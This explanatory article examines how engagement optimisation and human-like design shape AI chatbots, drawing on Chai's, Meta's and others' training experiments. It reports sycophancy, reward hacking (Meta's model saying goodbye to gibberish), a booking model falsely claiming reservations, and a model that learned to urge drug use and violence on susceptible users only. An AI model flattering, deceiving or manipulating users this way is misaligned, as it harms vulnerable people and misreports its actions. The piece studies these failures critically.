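# Engagement optimisation and human-like features in AI chatbots: voice, emotion recognition and laughter

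## What engagement optimisation and human-like features are

Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a product to increase a measure of its use. For an AI chatbot, engagement is how much and how often people use it, which companies track through conversation length, return visits, or reactions such as a thumbs-up. The term applies even if higher use is not the stated aim. A company that picks the version with the most thumbs-ups, believing it is the most helpful, is still optimising for engagement. Human-like features, which researchers call anthropomorphic, are design choices that make a system seem like a person, such as a name, an expressive voice, a laugh, or a message saying that the chatbot missed the user.

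Engagement optimisation and human-like features often occur together, most clearly in companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or character rather than mainly as a tool. But a company can use either without the other, for example by tuning a plain text assistant for return visits or by giving a laughing voice to a product it doesn't optimise for engagement. The concern about both is that they may draw people into emotional bonds with software and may feed delusions in vulnerable users, meaning people at higher risk of harm because of psychosis, mania, isolation, crisis or young age.

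### How a chatbot is made, and where users' behaviour enters

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on example conversations. For ChatGPT, the examples are ideal responses written by people or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

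In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Since people cannot rate millions of replies by hand, much of the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a reply is by some measure. Typically, people choose between two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. If the two replies score r(A) and r(B), a common formula for the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A scores two points higher. A developer can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further, by having the chatbot draft several replies and sending the user the one that scores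 highest.

At this stage, OpenAI combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Users' behaviour can influence training most directly here, because a reward model can learn from thumbs-ups, or from whether people kept talking, as easily as from paid raters' judgements.

A/B tests can also shape a chatbot's behaviour after training. In these experiments, live users randomly receive different versions of a product. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test itself doesn't change the model, but a company that tests every update and keeps the winner each time is selecting for whatever the test measures.

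Developers can also shape a chatbot's behaviour through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. It might tell the model to use a warm tone or to end each reply with a follow-up question. Developers can rewrite it in hours without retraining the model, and can use usage figures to guide the changes. They can tune the interface (notifications, buttons, the screen a user sees on leaving) in the same way. When a chatbot ends every reply with a question, it is usually impossible to tell without the company's own records whether the cause was a reward model, an A/B test or a line in the system prompt.

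### How a measure comes apart from the user's good

Retention is the share of users still active a given number of days after first use. If 1,000 people try an app and 300 are using it thirty days later, its 30-day retention is 30 per cent. Engineers who build recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos to show, define a similar measure for a single user. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the user comes back and does something within a set period, and 0 if not. A discount factor can make later returns count for less. Returns are hard to train on because they happen late, so the paper uses a prediction instead. One model estimates whether the user will open an item, and another estimates what the user will do after opening it. An unopened item has a reward of zero.

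That prediction is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to measure. If a company cares whether people are better off, retention is a proxy too. One proxy then depends on the other, and either can be a poor measure of what it stands in for.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem is worse for chatbots that give personal advice. Benefits such as less regret, progress towards a goal or a repaired friendship appear days or weeks after the conversation, and companies rarely follow up to measure them. Users can show approval at every turn, so training drifts towards winning it. Usage-based pricing and retention targets add to this pressure, even when a user would be better off talking to the chatbot less. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward signal instead of doing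 what its designers wanted the signal to measure. For example, a model might learn to praise every poem because praise gets thumbs-ups.

Chatbots have also become sycophantic, which means they tend to agree with, flatter or validate users at the cost of accuracy or the users' own interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how this affects people, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants only imagined a dispute, the drop in willingness reached 28 per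 cent. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again, so a company choosing between the two models by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one.

The figures reflect only the intentions participants stated after one session. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The figures therefore measure the difference between being endorsed and being challenged, and some of that difference may come from the challenge rather than the endorsement.

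How often sycophancy occurs depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

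### Features that make a chatbot seem human

Anthropomorphic features differ in what they work through: the system's words, its sound, its appearance, or its apparent perception of the user.

Every chatbot uses words, and those words can make it seem human. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, lists examples ranging from saying "I" to claiming a childhood in Shanghai, sadness at the user's bad news, or loneliness when the user is away. Pet names and declarations of friendship are other examples. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks 14 such behaviours in text, in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and attempts to build a relationship. These behaviours can appear without anyone designing them. Akbulut and colleagues report that about a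 fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data mention things only a person could do, such as crying at a film, and a model trained to imitate people will imitate this too.

Sound adds laughter, sighs, pauses and prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) reviews research finding that listeners infer age, personality and emotion from a voice alone. It pays particular attention to hesitations such as "um", which give a speech system time to prepare its next words and make it sound like a person. They can also lower the listener's confidence in the answer, which is useful if the answer is doubtful. Google put hesitations into Duplex, a system that made telephone calls, and people on the line believed they were talking to a human.

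Appearance covers avatars, from two dots for eyes to a realistic face, and smaller visual cues. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, gave six chatbots the same ten prompts and noted what the interfaces did. Most revealed their replies gradually, as if someone were typing, and most had a personified name or description. Bhat and Long treat the gradual typing as a staged pause for thought, which is partly unfair because language models do generate text piece by piece, though designers decide whether to show it that way. One researcher did all the coding, and they recorded which features were present but didn't test their effects.

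Unlike a chatbot's voice or laughter, emotion recognition concerns what the system takes in. The system infers a person's emotional state from signals such as voice, face or words. The user notices this only through the response, such as a softer tone after they say something in a shaky voice. Recalling what the user said last week can have a similar effect.

The effect of a human-like feature depends on which other features accompany it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes experiments in which non-verbal cues such as typing indicators and emoticons made a chatbot seem less human when they appeared alone, but more human when combined with a name or a conversational style. An experiment on "the effect of human-likeness" therefore tests one particular combination of cues.

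There are also good reasons to build human-like features. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) criticise research on the subject for dwelling on harms. They point to studies in which human-like agents gave students realistic practice, helped patients in virtual consultations keep to their treatment, or strengthened the working relationship in psychiatric care. They advise matching a system's human-likeness to its competence, because people tend to be put off by software that looks or acts more capable than it is.

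### How human-likeness could lead to harm

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the risks of human-like systems to two mechanisms, trust and emotional attachment. Repeated conversation with such a system produces trust based on a feeling of closeness rather than on how often the system has been right. People who trust it in this way disclose things they would normally tell only a partner or close friend. An empathetic reply invites further disclosure, and the user comes to see the system as someone with whom a relationship is possible. As a result, users may give away private data, defer to the system's opinions, or rely on it in a crisis that it handles badly. Some feel betrayed when it behaves inconsistently, and some feel guilty about neglecting it.

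The paper draws these possible harms from earlier work on robots, voice assistants and companion apps. It reports no new experiments, and it describes its longer-range predictions, such as people generally withdrawing from human company, as hypothetical.

The underlying reaction predates modern chatbots. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that found a keyword in a typed sentence and turned the sentence back as a question, as a psychotherapist might. This helped the user keep a "sense of being heard and understood". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, many users began to form emotional attachments during brief sessions, and they still felt that intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked.

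### Bonds and delusions

"Attachment" in such accounts can mean several different states. Liking is a favourable reaction that a single session can produce. Habit is routine use that may involve no feeling, such as opening a chatbot every morning to check code. Emotional dependence, which researchers measure by questionnaire, means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. Attachment in the psychological sense is a lasting emotional bond. Psychologists apply stricter criteria to it than to liking or frequent use, typically that the person seeks the other out for comfort under stress and suffers at separation.

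Akbulut and colleagues cite behaviour that goes beyond liking. Some users of voice assistants were reluctant to accept an equally capable replacement. Some users of Replika, a companion app, called themselves "heartbroken" when a change by the developers made their companions colder, and compared it to losing a loved one. Terms vary between studies, so it helps to check what each one measured. The "dependence" in the title of the paper by Cheng and colleagues is based largely on people's willingness to use the model again after one encounter, which is closer to liking.

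Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* defines a delusion, in clinical use, as a fixed, false and idiosyncratic belief. "Fixed" means that the person is certain and no argument to the contrary has any effect. "Idiosyncratic" means that the belief is peculiar to that person, and clinicians hesitate to call religious or cultural beliefs delusions when nobody can establish whether they are true. According to the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, as quoted by Improving MI Practices, a delusion is sometimes difficult to tell from a strongly held idea, and the distinction depends partly on how firmly the person holds the belief despite clear contrary evidence. If a chatbot persuades someone of a false mathematical discovery and they drop the idea when a mathematician points out the error, their belief was not a delusion in this sense.

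A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief that the user comes to hold firmly. The term describes how a conversation develops and is not a diagnosis.

### The causal chain

The case against engagement-driven, human-like chatbots combines three claims. The first is that optimising for engagement produces behaviour such as flattery or resistance to ending a conversation. The second is that this behaviour, together with human-like features, deepens the user's bond with the chatbot. The third is that the bond makes false beliefs harder to correct.

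Researchers can test whether optimisation changes a model's behaviour by training copies on different signals and comparing their replies, without involving users. To test whether a feature deepens users' bonds with a chatbot, they need to randomly assign people to versions with and without it and follow them over time. Random assignment matters because, as Abercrombie and colleagues note, chronically lonely people may be more prone to see objects as human. If a survey finds lonely people among the heaviest users, researchers cannot tell from it whether the chatbot made them lonely or they used it because they were lonely.

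The claim that a bond with a chatbot protects a false belief is the hardest to test. Researchers could test it directly by measuring how firmly people hold a false belief, showing them contrary evidence, and comparing people with strong and weak bonds. But they cannot ethically induce delusions, so the evidence on severe cases comes mostly from chat logs, press reports and lawsuits. Anderson and colleagues present their argument about training signals alongside press accounts of chatbots that kept affirming people as their sleep and judgement deteriorated. These accounts do not establish which signal produced the affirmation, or whether the person was already becoming ill.

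Flattery may strengthen a belief without attachment, and a friendly manner alone may have little effect on beliefs. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement from an unfamiliar system made people more confident that they were right after one sitting, before any bond could have formed. Their confidence did not differ significantly between warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones. However, the comparison of styles used a single written reply about an imagined dispute, so it does not show how a voice might affect beliefs over several weeks.

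## Chai and Meta AI: training chatbots on what users do

Companies rarely publish what happens when they train a chatbot on its users' behaviour, but Chai Research and Meta have done so. Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, while Meta ran its experiment on the Meta AI assistant. Both tested the results on live users. Chai trained mainly on whether people kept talking, and its conversations became longer. When Meta trained on users' heart emojis, its model began saying goodbye too early.

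### Chai: choosing the reply that keeps people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai's experiments. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Chai fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.

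Chai Research ultimately wanted to retain users, and in a blog post about the work it called 30-day retention its "north star metric". But retention takes a month to measure, and a bad model can drive users away in the meantime. For everyday testing, Chai used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session.

Conversation lengths varied enormously around that average. Of the 531,044 conversations on the app on 25 October 2022, half ended within ten messages, while about one in a thousand ran past 5,000. A few conversations that long can change an average substantially, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the measure steadier but less informative about heavy use. If a better reply lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 120, that conversation dropped out of the average. The measure also leaves out the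 very long exchanges in which attachment or a delusional spiral would be easiest to see.

To train a reward model, Chai needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to judge replies would have been expensive, and Chai doubted that outsiders could judge engagement well, so it based its labels on what users did. The continuation label counts a reply as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. If a user leaves after the chatbot's tenth reply, only that reply is labelled unengaging when K = 1, but the ninth is too when K = 2. Chai got its best results with K = 2.

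The continuation label is crude, since people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as their bus arriving. These cases should mostly even out over millions of conversations. A deeper problem is that a reply gets the same label whether it pleased the user or provoked or worried them into answering.

Chai's other main label came from a button that lets users ask for a different reply. A reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button and good otherwise. According to Chai Research, users retried about 20 per cent of replies, which gave the company some 14 million retry signals a day.

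Chai used the reward model for best-of-N selection, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot drafted N replies, usually four, and Chai sent the user the one the reward model scored highest. Suppose a user writes that work was awful today and the chatbot drafts the four replies below, shown with invented scores.

| Draft reply | Predicted chance that the user continues |
| --- | --- |
| "Sorry to hear that." | 0.52 |
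| "That sounds hard. Sleep well and take care!" | 0.31 |
| "You could talk to your manager." | 0.60 |
| "Oh no. What did your boss do this time?" | 0.83 |

The app sends the question about the boss. The user now gets more questions and fewer goodbyes, even though the chatbot itself has not changed and is as likely as before to draft a farewell.

Best-of-N selection can only favour behaviour that the chatbot already produces some of the time, so more drafts give it more to choose from. Going from 4 drafts to 16 lengthened Chai's conversations by about another 14 per cent. However, each draft takes computing time, and users dislike waiting. When Chai added an artificial delay of one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 per cent shorter.

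Chai's A/B tests usually ran for twelve hours and compared the chatbot with and without a reward model. With 12 million labelled replies, a reward model trained on continuation lengthened conversations by about 51 per cent. One trained on retries lengthened them by about 21 per cent. The continuation label had a built-in advantage because it is nearly the same as the measure Chai used to compare the two.

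Users' star ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by about 1 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Since 84 per cent of ratings were four stars, the label carried little information. Predicting whether a reply would avoid the lowest ratings worked better, with gains of 9 to 10 per cent.

Chai also found that adding data lengthened conversations more than enlarging the reward model did. Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. A company with many users therefore has a commercial reason to keep and use their conversations.

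### Longer conversations and returning users

Twelve-hour tests could not show whether users came back, so Chai ran a separate thirty-day test on new users, comparing three reward models with the plain chatbot. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
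| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The gains are relative to the plain chatbot. If 10 in 100 new users of the plain chatbot were active on day 30, a gain of 30.3 per cent would raise that to about 13. Chai did not publish the actual starting figure.

The reward model trained on the continuation target lengthened conversations most but kept the fewest users of the three. Its retention was lower than the other two by more than the margins of error, which are about 4.5 points either way on each figure. The combined target's lead over the retry target is uncertain given those margins.

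This casts doubt on Chai's use of conversation length as a proxy for retention. Chai said it ran a month-long test only on reward models that beat the previous best on conversation length. If it had applied that rule strictly to these three, it would have given only the continuation model the longer test and never learned that the other two kept more users. Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that a gain of up to 70 per cent in conversation length "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30 per cent. But in the thirty-day test, the model with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 17 per cent.

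It is unclear why training on retries kept more users. The retry label may have been a better guide to quality, because a retry is a fairly clear sign of a bad reply, whereas conversations end for many reasons. But all three reward models cut retries by about the same amount, so the number of retries cannot itself explain the difference in retention. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse how the chosen replies differed in content. Their paper is also unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be.

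### Meta: training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using a different signal to change the model itself. The signal is the Love Reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a reply by holding a finger on it. The paper lists other signals that would have fitted the method, including thumbs-ups, whether the user continues and whether the user returns the next day.

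They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active one to two weeks later. If 30 per cent of users would otherwise return, that would mean about 31.6 per cent returning. The equivalent increase in odds for thumbs-ups was 5 per cent.

The correlation shows that Meta picked hearts with retention in mind, but a chatbot that collects more hearts won't necessarily keep more users. People who already like a product probably both heart its replies and come back to it.

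Users heart only about 0.1 per cent of replies. Meta assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearted replies among them to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. When P[Love] compared a hearted reply with an unhearted one, it scored the hearted reply higher about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score also predicted the change in hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect).

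However, P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The replies it scored highly were often emotional or encouraging messages, or farewells, and one told the user to "know you're loved". A chatbot trained to produce more of these would also seem more human, even if nobody intended it.

A missing heart is also weak evidence that a user disliked a reply. Someone who asks for a recipe, cooks it happily and never taps the heart button leaves the same record as someone who hated the recipe. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats such records as depending on both whether the user likes the reply and whether they bother to react, and aims to estimate the first from data that mix the two. P[Love] predicts the combined result, so it may favour replies that prompt people to react over replies they value without reacting.

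Meta then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, a copy generated four replies, a reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the copy towards that reply. Chai had also used best-of-N selection, but to filter replies one at a time rather than to change how the model would write in future. A penalty limited how far each of Meta's copies could drift from the original model.

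This process used P[Love] alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, each of which scored replies to its own set of prompts. For all three copies, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0 for the baseline copy, 0.1 for the copy Meta called moderate and 0.3 for the one it called aggressive. Meta then compared the copies in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each, and separately scored them on fixed sets of prompts.

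| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, these gains are small in absolute terms. The aggressive copy received about 1,280 hearts per million replies, against 1,000 for the baseline. The moderate copy gained about 97 hearts per million, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 187. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

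Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 per cent in the moderate copy and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The average gap between the baseline and aggressive copies was 0.25, and under the preference formula in the previous section, people should prefer a reply that scores 0.25 higher about 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest loss, and it is only a reward model's estimate, as Meta did not ask users how helpful they found the replies.

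Increasing hearts conflicted more directly with safety. Users seldom heart a refusal, even when refusing is right, so P[Love] gave some proper refusals low scores. Meta tried filtering unsafe examples out of the training data, found that this barely helped, and relied on the safety reward model to counteract the problem. Safety violations still rose in both copies. Han and colleagues describe their method as increasing hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which overstates the results, especially for the aggressive copy.

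Users of other chatbots show the same tendency. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. They also read the conversations and saw users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests. In one collection, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it.

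The most visible change in Meta's chatbot was its tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The training increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the kinds of conversation where emotional bonds seem most likely to form. Meta did not ask whether these users felt closer to the chatbot.

### Why the model kept saying goodbye

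People often heart a reply at the end of a pleasant conversation. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The user may well have been thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the label applied only to the last reply. P[Love] therefore gave goodbyes higher scores, and the chatbot, trained to raise its score, learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over.

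This is a case of reward hacking. Goodbyes were about four times as common in the aggressive copy as in the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive copy sometimes output a goodbye turn after turn.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive copy. But goodbyes nearly tripled in the moderate copy too, and in one sample conversation it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both copies also asked follow-up questions, such as how else they could help, about half as often as the baseline did.

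Asking fewer follow-up questions is not necessarily bad for users. When a user said their day was going badly, the reply with the higher P[Love] score added reassurance and a list of places to find support, while the baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The list would serve some people better, but others would feel that the chatbot was getting rid of them.

The researchers limited the problem by trying different weights and avoiding the highest. They also suggest a more targeted remedy, counting the P[Love] score only if the reply scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit when the user seemed to be leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. They had not tested this remedy when they published.

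### Which signal, which behaviour

Chai and Meta both optimised for engagement. Chai's continuation label favoured prolonging conversations because it rewarded replies that people answered, but Meta's hearts favoured ending them because they rewarded replies that people tended to receive just before they left. Given the four drafts about the awful day at work, P[Love] might well have chosen the farewell, which the continuation model ranked last. It is therefore hard to predict how a chatbot optimised for engagement will behave without knowing which signal the company used.

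The two experiments used different models, users and training methods, so they can't be compared cleanly. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) made a better comparison in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, testing several signals on a single chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot, using 3.1 million of its replies to the public. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it, had BlenderBot draft 20 replies, and picked the draft the classifier scored highest. They then used a language model to check the chosen replies for unwanted behaviour, and its judgements matched their own more than 90 per cent of the time.

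When Pang and colleagues selected for whether the user replied at all, which is Chai's continuation label with K = 1, the share of controversial replies from the chatbot rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. More replies also wandered off topic. The researchers suggest that a provocative reply may goad the user into answering once more. Paid judges did not prefer these replies to BlenderBot's ordinary ones.

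Selecting for a joyful answer of at least five words, by contrast, reduced controversial replies to 8.5 per cent and unfriendly ones to 6 per cent. The judges preferred the results to the ordinary replies by 9.5 percentage points. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

The joy signal and Meta's hearts both reward replies that make users happy, but they differ in timing, which can apparently matter as much as the feeling they capture. Under the joy signal, a reply counts as good only if the user writes back, while a heart can be the last thing a user does. Selecting for joy raised the share of replies that sought information from the user from 32.5 to 49 per cent, whereas training on hearts halved follow-up questions.

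These experiments do not show which signal is better for users. Neither Chai nor Meta measured wellbeing, for instance by asking users about loneliness, sleep, mood or dependence on the chatbot, and neither reported separate results for young or vulnerable users. Chai assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves. Han and colleagues were more careful, describing hearts as a practical proxy and writing that they did not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction directly. The data from these experiments would look the same whether longer conversations comforted a lonely person or kept that person from sleep.

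### What Chai and Meta have published since

Chai still chooses its models by how users respond, but it now tests them much faster. A speaker for the company told the Latent Space podcast that it evaluated between 20 and 50 models a day to see which ones users found more engaging or entertaining. It tested at least 100 a week, up from about three.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another Chai paper, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align" with what is truly of interest, and adds average time spent per visiting user as a measure. This gives the company more information about how absorbed users are, but not about whether they benefit from the time.

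Chai's recent public statements are less detailed. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* reports that the company now applies reinforcement learning to a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times the size of GPT-J, and sees continuous improvement as it adds computing power. It does not specify what improved. Chai Research's *Applied Research* gives "monetization and engagement" as examples of metrics that rise when the company's AI gets better.

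Meta has published much more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's declared goal was engagement, which it divided into breadth and depth. Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters during a test week, and depth measures how much they use them, counting only people who use them at all. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

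The main reward in this project came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also built models to predict user behaviour, such as whether users would reply within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. The team concluded that the models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit.

One reason was that users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, the same pattern that had produced Meta AI's goodbyes. Nie and colleagues compared the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up when a character gave a concrete answer but not when it asked a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to answer at length when it should have asked a question. Meta eventually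 used the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-ups only to help rank candidate replies for its training examples.

Using annotators did not prevent reward hacking either. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas successful versions usually had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. With live users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 had also begun to use emojis heavily. The team concluded that it had pushed the model into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable, and afterwards it treated any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

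That limit keeps a flawed reward model from reducing engagement, but users could still be worse off if engagement is a poor proxy for their good. Nie and colleagues describe the product as supporting entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but they report no measure of wellbeing. They do report that the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent over the 15 versions. Hearts had produced a change in the same direction in Meta AI.

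### Learning from what users object to

A user's next message can give a developer more information than whether the user stayed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on complaints. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user points out that they wanted one word. For each word in the reply, the method compares the model's original probability of writing it (p_before) with the probability after the model has seen the complaint (p_after). The training signal for that word is log(p_after / p_before).

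If the probability of the first surplus word falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the signal is about −2.5, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. The word "yes" would be about as likely as before, so its signal would be near zero and the model would keep using it. Unlike a heart or a continued conversation, the complaint shows which part of the reply was wrong, and it does not reward the model for keeping the user around.

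Users' corrections are still a noisy training signal. Liu and colleagues rewrote replies based on users' objections and trained on the results. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests. A user can also object to an accurate reply because it is unwelcome, and training on that objection would teach sycophancy.

Meta researchers have combined users' corrections with knowledge of the individual user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes one method that rewrites unsatisfactory replies according to what the user said next. Another builds a profile from a user's long-term history, which a reward model then uses to rank possible replies. Using a profile could suit both people who want short answers and people who want long ones. It could also reward flattery only for the people who respond well to it, a risk other researchers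 have examined with simulated users.

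## An experiment in which a model learned to single out susceptible users

A chatbot trained on its users' approval could learn to treat most people well and a few very badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in the small group of users who rewarded it for doing so, while giving sensible advice to almost everyone else.

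### Training on simulated approval

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user tells a therapy app about a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. In the second, a user asks for a booking, the booking system returns an error that only the model can see, and the model has to reply to the user. In the third, a user asks for advice on whether to take a risk, such as skipping medication. In the fourth, a user whose views are evident asks a political question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for these conversations.

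The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone safety training. A second copy usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations, counted the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two rated replies to the same prompt.

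### When every user rewarded harmful replies

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means. Vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable, since a person in crisis may still prefer honest advice and rate it highly.

In the first runs, every user was gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The therapy model told a chef with a past overdose that taking heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. The booking model told users it had made reservations when it had not. Average ratings rose from 4.3 to 8.6 in therapy conversations and from 2.9 to 8.3 in bookings.

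Some of this behaviour also spread to situations outside the training. A model trained only on advice about risks began lying about bookings too, and its booking rating rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

### When only 2 per cent did

Many people who tell a therapist about their gambling would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mix of gameable and other users. The model now received a short profile of each user, which simulated a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily led, and the others as independent. The researchers also gave the simulator different instructions for each group. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to spend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to.

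Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies and to behave appropriately with the rest. As an illustration, the researchers wrote two profiles of a restaurant owner called Mateo that differed only in character traits. Both Mateos sent the same message about losing their temper with staff and family. The model offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger. It told the other Mateo to shout more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

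The average ratings from Williams and colleagues show the same split.

| Therapy model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

Both groups rated the model trained on the mixed population higher than the original, but its rating from gameable users rose only about half as much as when every user was gameable. In a blog post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. The two findings are compatible if the replies were harmful about as often but less effusive.

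GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged which replies were harmful. On milder subjects such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only when shown that the user was gullible. This could exaggerate the measured difference in harm between the groups, but it doesn't affect the users' ratings or explain the two replies to Mateo.

### Why the objective favours targeting

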